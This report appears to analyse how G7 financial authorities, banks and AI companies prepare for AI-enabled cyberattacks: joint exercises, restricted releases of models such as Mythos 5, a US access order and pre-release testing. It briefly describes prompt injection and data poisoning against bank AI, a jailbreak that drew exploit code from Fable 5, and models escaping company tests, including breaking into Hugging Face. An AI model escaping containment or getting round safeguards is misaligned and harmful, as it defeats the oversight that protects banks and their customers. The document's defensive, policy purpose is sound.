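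This step is realistic. In more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers barely managed to fix flaws before attackers exploited them, up 20 percentage points from 2025, according to IMF figures that Colliander cited.

By 11 a.m. the authorities also have to agree on their public statements. If Japan names its affected bank, journalists will ask the UK and Canada for names too, and silence may make lenders suspicious of every bank that uses the program. The players could agree to publish the names together or, if they have confirmed it, to say only that no customer has lost money.

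The Bank of England cannot create Canadian dollars, but it could obtain them from the Bank of Canada and lend them to the London bank. The two central banks could use their existing *swap line*, a standing arrangement to exchange currencies. The rehearsal would test whether the right people could activate the swap line that afternoon, and whether the London bank had assets ready to pledge.

For the last step, the players could draw on the best practice on reconnection that the G7 Cyber Expert Group published in 2025. They would have to use it to make a decision about a particular bank while that bank's customers waited for their wages.

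#### What AI would change

Suppose Japan's supervisors need an hour to get permission to warn other countries and 45 minutes to find the right people in London and Toronto. Arranging a joint call takes another 75 minutes, and agreeing to switch off the program takes two hours:

**Time to a joint decision = 1 + 0.75 + 1.25 + 2 = 5 hours.**

The quickest AI run in the Zero Energy test took only 18 minutes longer than the authorities took to act, so an attacker that fast would have almost finished by then. If the duty supervisor could send a warning without permission, using a recently checked contact list, the first two steps might take 15 minutes together, cutting the total to three and a half hours. Most of the remaining time is spent arguing, and countries can reduce it only by settling some of the arguments in advance.

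The planning team could simulate a faster attack without a new kind of exercise by sending the news faster. A more demanding AI scenario would have the attacker adapt. For example, the three countries could switch off the shared program at 9:30, only for intruders to get into two more banks an hour later through unrelated flaws. The authorities could then no longer protect everyone by dealing with one supplier, and would have to decide whether to disconnect the affected banks themselves.

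Officials would also need to know whom to call at an AI company. If investigators find that the attacker is using a commercial model, the company can close the account, though this wouldn't be possible if the attacker had downloaded an open model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so a British supervisor might call the company directly or go through the US Treasury, which could waste an hour. A call would be even more useful if a model had escaped from a company's own test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, because the company might be able to stop it at once.

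### The exercises of 2019, 2024 and 2026

The Banque de France organised the G7's first cross-border cyberattack exercise in June 2019, with 24 financial authorities. The scenario was malware in a technical component that much of the financial sector used, so officials were worried about shared dependencies long before frontier AI.

In April 2024 the Cyber Expert Group ran another exercise, simulating a cyberattack on financial firms and market infrastructure in every G7 member. According to the Banque de France, 23 authorities took part, including finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market regulators, and so did participants from private industry. The main aim was to improve how the authorities communicated and coordinated their responses. Inviting private firms to the AI exercises would continue an existing practice.

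The most recent exercise ended on 18 May 2026, the day the finance ministers discussed AI-enabled attacks in Paris. It again simulated a large attack across all G7 members. According to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), it tested improvements officials had identified in earlier simulations and workshops on response, recovery and crisis communication. The group mentioned the same types of public authority as in 2024 but did not say how many, and it did not mention private firms or AI.

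| Exercise | Participants | Invented attack | Published aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 24 authorities | Malware in a widely used component | Coordinating across borders |
| April 2024 | 23 authorities and private firms | A large attack on firms and infrastructure in all G7 members | Better communication and coordination |
| May 2026 | Finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and market regulators | A large attack across all G7 members | Testing improvements from earlier exercises |

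These are aims, and the G7 has published very little about what went wrong. After the May exercise, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) and the Bank of Canada (2026) released nearly the same text but quoted different officials. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada's governor, said such exercises let authorities "test and align" their preparations. Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that disruption could cross borders and that authorities needed the right tools to respond together. Neither remark is evidence that the authorities performed well.

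The Cyber Expert Group has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently. This may be the most useful result of the May exercise, because officials who have met in an exercise find it easier to call one another in an emergency, and that benefit fades as people change jobs. If one official in five changed jobs each year, only about a third of the original players would still be in their posts after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which is roughly the gap between the first two exercises. After two years 64% would remain, and after one year 80%. The pace of AI progress is another reason to shorten the gap.

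The announcements from Bangkok did not make clear whether the AI exercises would be part of this strategy. Using the same group and procedures would save time and spare officials from building a second contact list. The United States is due to take over the G7 presidency from France, so it will strongly influence the timing. Francis Brooke of the US Treasury said in the May release that his department looked forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the Cyber Expert Group.

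### The September 2025 statement on AI

The group had begun preparing for AI-enabled attacks before Mythos. In a September 2025 statement, which the UK government published that October, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) warned that AI could make attacks more frequent and more damaging. Attackers might use AI to write convincing fraudulent messages, search networks and software for weaknesses, or create malware that changes to avoid detection. The group also thought AI could help defenders spot unusual activity, find flaws and decide which to patch first.

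It also described attacks on banks' own AI systems. In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model, so that a fraud detector, for instance, learns to ignore certain thefts. In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a payment request containing text that tells a bank's AI assistant to reveal confidential information. Such an attack in a G7 exercise would be a good test of whether supervisors know how their banks use AI.

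The statement consists largely of questions and suggestions, and sets no guidance or regulatory expectations. One question for financial firms is whether their incident plans take account of "AI-enhanced attacks and AI-specific incidents". The planned exercises would test much the same thing about the authorities' plans. The group also warned that an incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many firms, depending on how important the service was to them and how easily they could replace it. An attack on an AI company that cut off banks in several countries from the same fraud detection system would also make a good exercise scenario.

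The statement is otherwise of limited use as a plan. It was written before AISI had seen a model take over a simulated corporate network, and it describes most of the dangers as things AI could or might do. It advises authorities to improve their own understanding of AI, work with technology companies and include AI in their existing risk management. An exercise would show how far they have followed this advice. For example, if nobody in the room can judge whether a reported AI attack is technically possible, the authority needs to hire someone who can.

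### What a rehearsal can achieve

Exercises are good at revealing where authority is unclear. In the invented scenario, British and Canadian supervisors might each assume that the other had called the supplier. They would discover the mistake within minutes and could correct it by adding a line to a manual. In a real attack, the same mistake can delay the response by hours, and the New York Fed's simulation showed how much the shortage of money grows the longer a payment outage lasts.

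But a rehearsal does not repair systems. Even if the three countries agreed on everything by 9:30 a.m., the Tokyo bank would still have to rebuild its payment system. If firms plan poorly, good coordination will mostly help authorities share information about the damage faster. Colliander wrote that Sweden's financial regulator reviewed 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading venues and reported in May 2026 that many did not meet the EU's rules on digital resilience. Their weaknesses included poor plans for crises and recovery.

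An exercise can still help officials see which repairs matter most. Suppose the authorities have assumed in their manuals that a large bank can resume payments within a day. If an engineer from the bank says during the exercise that it would take three, the authorities know that they must either press the bank to recover faster or prepare to support other banks for longer. This is a strong argument for inviting private firms, but supervisors may speak less freely in front of the banks they supervise, and banks may hide problems from their supervisors. The organisers could hold a session for the authorities alone and bring in the firms afterwards.

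Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether exercises work. The Cyber Expert Group announced that it had "successfully concluded" the May exercise, but outsiders don't know how long the authorities took to reach one another or which decisions they failed to make. The 2026 exercise tested earlier improvements, which suggests that the group follows up its findings, but it has not published what the improvements were or whether they worked.

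The G7 has good reason to keep the details private. A hostile state could exploit knowing which country responds slowest, and officials would take fewer risks in the exercise if they expected their mistakes to be made public. But as with CBEST, general figures would reveal little sensitive information. The G7 could publish, for example, how many of the changes from the previous exercise it had completed on time.

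The G7's membership is a more serious limitation, because it leaves out China, Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea, and banks in some of these places are closely tied to G7 markets. When LockBit attacked ICBC's New York brokerage in 2023, its parent bank in China provided the money that prevented a larger problem. A G7 exercise could include such a brokerage, but someone would have to guess how the Chinese authorities would behave. The autumn's attacks on South Korean banks, which exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people according to Colliander, also took place outside the G7.

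Eelco Heinen, the Dutch finance minister, voiced the complaint of countries outside the G7 when he said that only a few countries have the technology but the whole world could suffer from it, Kommersant reported. The Netherlands is in a better position than most of these countries, because the European Central Bank supervises its largest banks and the EU takes part in G7 finance meetings. Singapore and South Korea have no such representation.

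There are good arguments for starting with a small group. Countries will share their weaknesses only with governments they trust, and G7 members suspect some governments outside the group of sponsoring attacks. The members also issue the dollar, euro, yen and pound, so their central banks would have to provide much of the emergency money in an international crisis. G7 regulators also supervise foreign banks' branches in their own countries, which gives the G7 some information about banks based elsewhere.

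These arguments justify keeping the most sensitive exercises within the G7, but not avoiding all contact with other financial centres. The Financial Stability Board includes China, Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea, and could bring them into a simpler exercise. Members could rehearse their response to an accidental outage at a shared supplier and practise only the first warning calls, so nobody would have to reveal a weakness.

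## Who gets the strongest AI models, and what is tested before release

Exercises prepare authorities to respond once an attack has begun. AI companies and governments can also affect how much damage attackers do by deciding who may use the strongest models and when. Banks and their software suppliers can use a model to find the same flaws a criminal could find with it, so it matters who gets the model first.

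### How the order changes the exposure window

When the two sides get a model on different days, the formula for the exposure window needs one more term:

**Exposure window = time to fix − time to exploit − defenders' head start, or zero if the result is negative.**

The time to fix a flaw is now counted from the day defenders get the model, and the time to exploit it from the day attackers do. Suppose defenders need 40 days to find a flaw using the model, write a patch and install it, while attackers need five days to find the same flaw and build an exploit.

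| Who gets the model first (invented example) | Defenders' head start | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders, by 60 days | 60 days | None |
| Both on the same day | 0 days | 35 days |
| Attackers, by 60 days | −60 days | 95 days |

If defenders get the model first, the patch is in place 20 days before attackers can start looking. But a bank that takes 120 days would still be exposed for 55 days, and the many unfixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger suggest that slow repairs are common. Giving a supplier early access can also harm its slower customers, because the supplier's patch can reveal the flaw to attackers who do not have the model.

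A simultaneous release favours attackers at first, because they can act on a discovery immediately while a bank has to test its repair.

Attackers could get ahead by stealing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and running the model without safeguards while most defenders are still waiting for access. They can also benefit when a company publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the *open-weight* model, and a criminal can use it the same day, while a bank may spend two months deciding whether it is safe to run near its code. Some of that caution is sensible. The NCSC advises organisations that search for flaws with AI to limit what the system can reach, ideally to testing or development environments, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

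### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic tried to help defenders first by limiting Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing. Computer Weekly described the aim as giving some of the world's largest technology companies a head start. JPMorgan Chase was among the first partners Anthropic named. Banks outside the project could benefit only indirectly, when a partner such as Microsoft fixed a product they used.

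On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it, for defensive work.

Fable 5's safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look harmful. A bank and a thief can use identical wording to ask for flaws in the bank's software. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block such ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably harmless, and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. So a bank with only the public version may get weaker help finding flaws in its own software, which is what it wants a strong model for.

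OpenAI runs a similar programme of trusted access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The companies know their models best, and somebody has to decide who gets access. But a company has reason to favour large customers, and a bank it turns down cannot appeal to a regulator.

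Wider access also increases the risk of misuse, which may be why a company might hesitate to admit every bank. As an invented example, if each partner had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of letting a criminal use its account, the chance of at least one case that year would be about 10% with 100 partners and 63% with 1,000. The company can at least close a misused account, whereas it cannot take back stolen weights.

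### The US order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

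The government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, found by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the conclusion, replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same code. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

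The US applied the restriction unevenly while it lasted. On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 (Axios, *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). Neither the White House nor OpenAI explained why the release was allowed. The US later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

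Mythos 5 returned more slowly than Fable 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that on 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore the model to more than 100 US companies and institutions, though it was unclear which ones. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to US-based organisations with federal approval (Newsday, 2026). Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

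The episode shows why it is risky for a bank to build its defences around one model. A London bank that used Fable 5 to check its software would have lost access late on a Friday evening and waited 19 days to get it back, while an attacker using a downloaded model would have been unaffected. The bank could keep a second company's model ready, but a wider US order might block both. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines would be weaker, but nobody could withdraw it.

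### "Trusted partners" and Japan's banks

Foreign governments had been seeking access before the order. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order prompted the G7 leaders, who met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme. It would let approved countries or companies outside the US use advanced American models for cyber defence, techpartner.news reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that European access was in America's interest too because "our financial systems are interconnected". If a bank in Frankfurt cannot send payments, banks in New York may run short of money.

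If the partners were countries, a government could pass its access on to small banks or to the suppliers they share. If AI companies or US officials instead approved firms one at a time, the largest multinational banks would probably get access first.

The US also has reasons to refuse allies access to the strongest models. Chatham House noted reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A government that uses software flaws to attack others may not want foreign defenders to find and fix them. In July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

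In an interview published on 2 July, Satsuki Katayama said she was negotiating with the US to get Japan's major financial institutions access to advanced AI models, according to Adnkronos. Japan's Financial Services Agency was considering using such models in cyberattack drills at banks. Katayama said a hierarchy with the US at the top "has already been established". She was seeking access only for major institutions, so Japan's regional banks might not get direct access even if the negotiations succeeded.

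| Issue | Latest public development | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Mythos | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September | Only approved Glasswing partners may use it |
| US order on foreign nationals | The government lifted it on 30 June | No longer in force |
| "Trusted partners" scheme | G7 leaders discussed it in June | No announced agreement |
| Access for Japan's banks | Katayama described negotiations in July | No announced result |

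### Small banks

A small bank faces many of the same software flaws as a large one, because the number depends more on the software it runs than on how many customers it has. Suppose a bank with three technology staff learns of 400 flaws a month and spends 15 minutes assessing each one. The assessment alone takes 100 hours, well over half of one person's working month. At a large bank with 200 security staff, the same work would take less than 1% of the team's time.

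Small banks also have fewer tools. On 27 August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter urging businesses to use frontier AI to improve their security, according to Pinsent Masons. Some signatories sell these models, though the advice may still be right. But a small bank may have nobody who can check a model's findings, and it usually cannot fix the flaws itself because it buys most of its software. It would probably benefit more from its suppliers having access to Mythos than from having access itself.

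A small bank has little bargaining power to make a supplier fix flaws within a week. If it left, the supplier would lose one minor customer, while the bank would face a long and risky move to another system. Several hundred small banks could negotiate together through a trade association, or their supervisors could question the supplier on their behalf.

#### Bowman's case for lighter oversight

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that supervisors should fit their demands to a bank's size and risk. In July she told a Financial Stability Board event that what suits large institutions with complex AI "is not appropriate for smaller institutions with less complex AI uses". The quote appears in *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026) from ICBA, which represents small US banks, which benefit from this position. Randall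 (2026) described her speech as a call to scale back requirements on smaller institutions in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*.

Bowman's July argument is persuasive about how banks use AI. A bank that uses a chatbot to draft letters should not have to produce the same documents as one that lets AI approve loans. Defence against cyberattacks is different because attackers choose which banks to target. On 29 September, Bowman told a workshop for community banks, the small local banks common in the US, that boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents, but that supervisors should still tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

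The objection is that attackers may target the weakest firm, and AI could make doing so more profitable. In the example below, a thief can steal much more from a large bank but is much more likely to succeed at a small one.

| Invented example | Large bank | Small bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 20% |
| Amount stolen if it does | $20 million | $500,000 |
| Average amount stolen per attack | $400,000 | $100,000 |
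| Average profit if an attack costs $200,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Average profit if an attack costs $5,000 | $395,000 | $95,000 |

When an attack needs an expensive team, small banks are safe because they are not worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, they lose that protection even though their defences are no worse. Large banks are still richer targets, but an attacker can target hundreds of small ones. The damage might also spread to large banks. The New York Fed's economists found that groups of small banks could sometimes leave a very large one short of money.

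Bowman's position is defensible against this objection if supervisors reduce paperwork without requiring less protection. A small bank could skip a 60-page AI policy but still have to keep tested backups and require more than a password for remote access. Supervisors can also provide practical help. The workshop where she spoke included a tabletop exercise, according to the Chicago Fed's *2026 Community Bank Cyber Workshop* (2026). If lighter oversight meant that nobody checked the backups, small banks would save some money but be easier to attack.

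### What happens before a model's release

Before a company releases a model, testers usually measure what it can do with its safeguards off, for example by having it attack a simulated network, and then try to bypass the safeguards that customers will face. Whether a very capable model is fit for public release may depend on how dependable those safeguards are.

Government bodies do some of the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

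Amazon's narrower jailbreak was still enough to bring about the June order. AI companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much more can the user do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
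- How easily can others find or obtain it?

A jailbreak would score high on all four questions if anyone could find it online and it let a beginner break into many kinds of bank system on the first try. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. With a common scale, the company and the government might still score the same jailbreak differently, but they would have to say which question they disagreed about.

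After the order, Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. An executive order of 2 June had already provided for the US government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner. The preview is voluntary, and the threshold for inclusion is classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

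In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Britain's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable US organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, and that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had never before been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The Bank of England relies on AISI's results, so each missed test gives it less warning of new dangers.

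Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that the same rules should apply to all frontier developers. A US law of this kind would not automatically give British testers access, so the UK would still have to negotiate for it.

### Bailey's Zurich lecture

On 9 November Andrew Bailey gave a lecture at the University of Zurich entitled *Central Bank Independence in Today's World* (2026). Most of what he said about AI concerned investment and share prices, but he also called for more extensive testing of models before and after release, and for better reporting, monitoring and investigation of incidents, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He said testing might show that people needed more ways to intervene in AI systems.

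The main argument for going beyond bank defences is efficiency. If one company corrects a dangerous model before release, thousands of banks don't have to defend themselves against it. Another reason, which Bailey gave, is that a loss of public trust in AI could reduce the value of AI investments. That would be a concern for financial stability even without a cyberattack.

Tests after release are necessary because models and the ways people use them keep changing. An update to Mythos Preview, for instance, completed a simulated attack that the earlier version had failed. Prompt incident reports would also help. If a model escaped from a company's test by using a forgotten password on a shared server, and the company reported it within days, other developers could check their own servers and banks could look for similar traces. This might prevent another model from escaping the same way.

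On 30 September, Bailey said that powerful AI systems had to be understood and controlled before regulation was addressed (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). Popowicz (2026) described the same idea more dramatically in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. Without any rules, testing depends on companies' consent, as AISI found in September. The Bank of England cannot compel AI companies to take part because it does not regulate them. It is reasonable to learn how a technology behaves before writing detailed rules for it, so a law could require tests and incident reports now and leave the detailed limits on models until later.

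A kill switch would need careful planning too. If many banks used the model to detect fraud, switching it off to stop an attack would also remove part of their defences.

### Models that nobody can recall

The main objection to relying on tests and controls comes from open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add a classifier or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of these things to copies people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards.

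In the June dispute, for example, one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's findings in Anthropic's tests, including the exploit code, was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. No order to Anthropic could have kept that ability from a criminal who had already downloaded Kimi. However, the flaws were relatively simple, so the result does not show that Kimi could match Mythos on difficult ones.

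Governments could ask developers to submit open-weight models for testing before release, while the developers can still withhold the weights. But British or American officials would have little power over a company in China. Katayama wanted Japan, the US and Europe to cooperate because criminals might one day use advanced Chinese models in attacks. AISI could still help banks by testing such a model on the day it appears and telling them what capabilities attackers had gained.

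Controls on the strongest closed models can also give defenders time. If open models trail closed ones by four months, the low end of Breeden's estimate, a bank or supplier with early access would have a head start of about 120 days, three times the 40 days needed for a repair in the example above. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges companies to use this period to patch the most important flaws that frontier models reveal, and then to install AI defences that watch for new ones. A bank without early access has to rely on its suppliers to find and patch the flaws. If they do not, it may be unable to look for them until a comparable open model appears, when attackers can start looking too.
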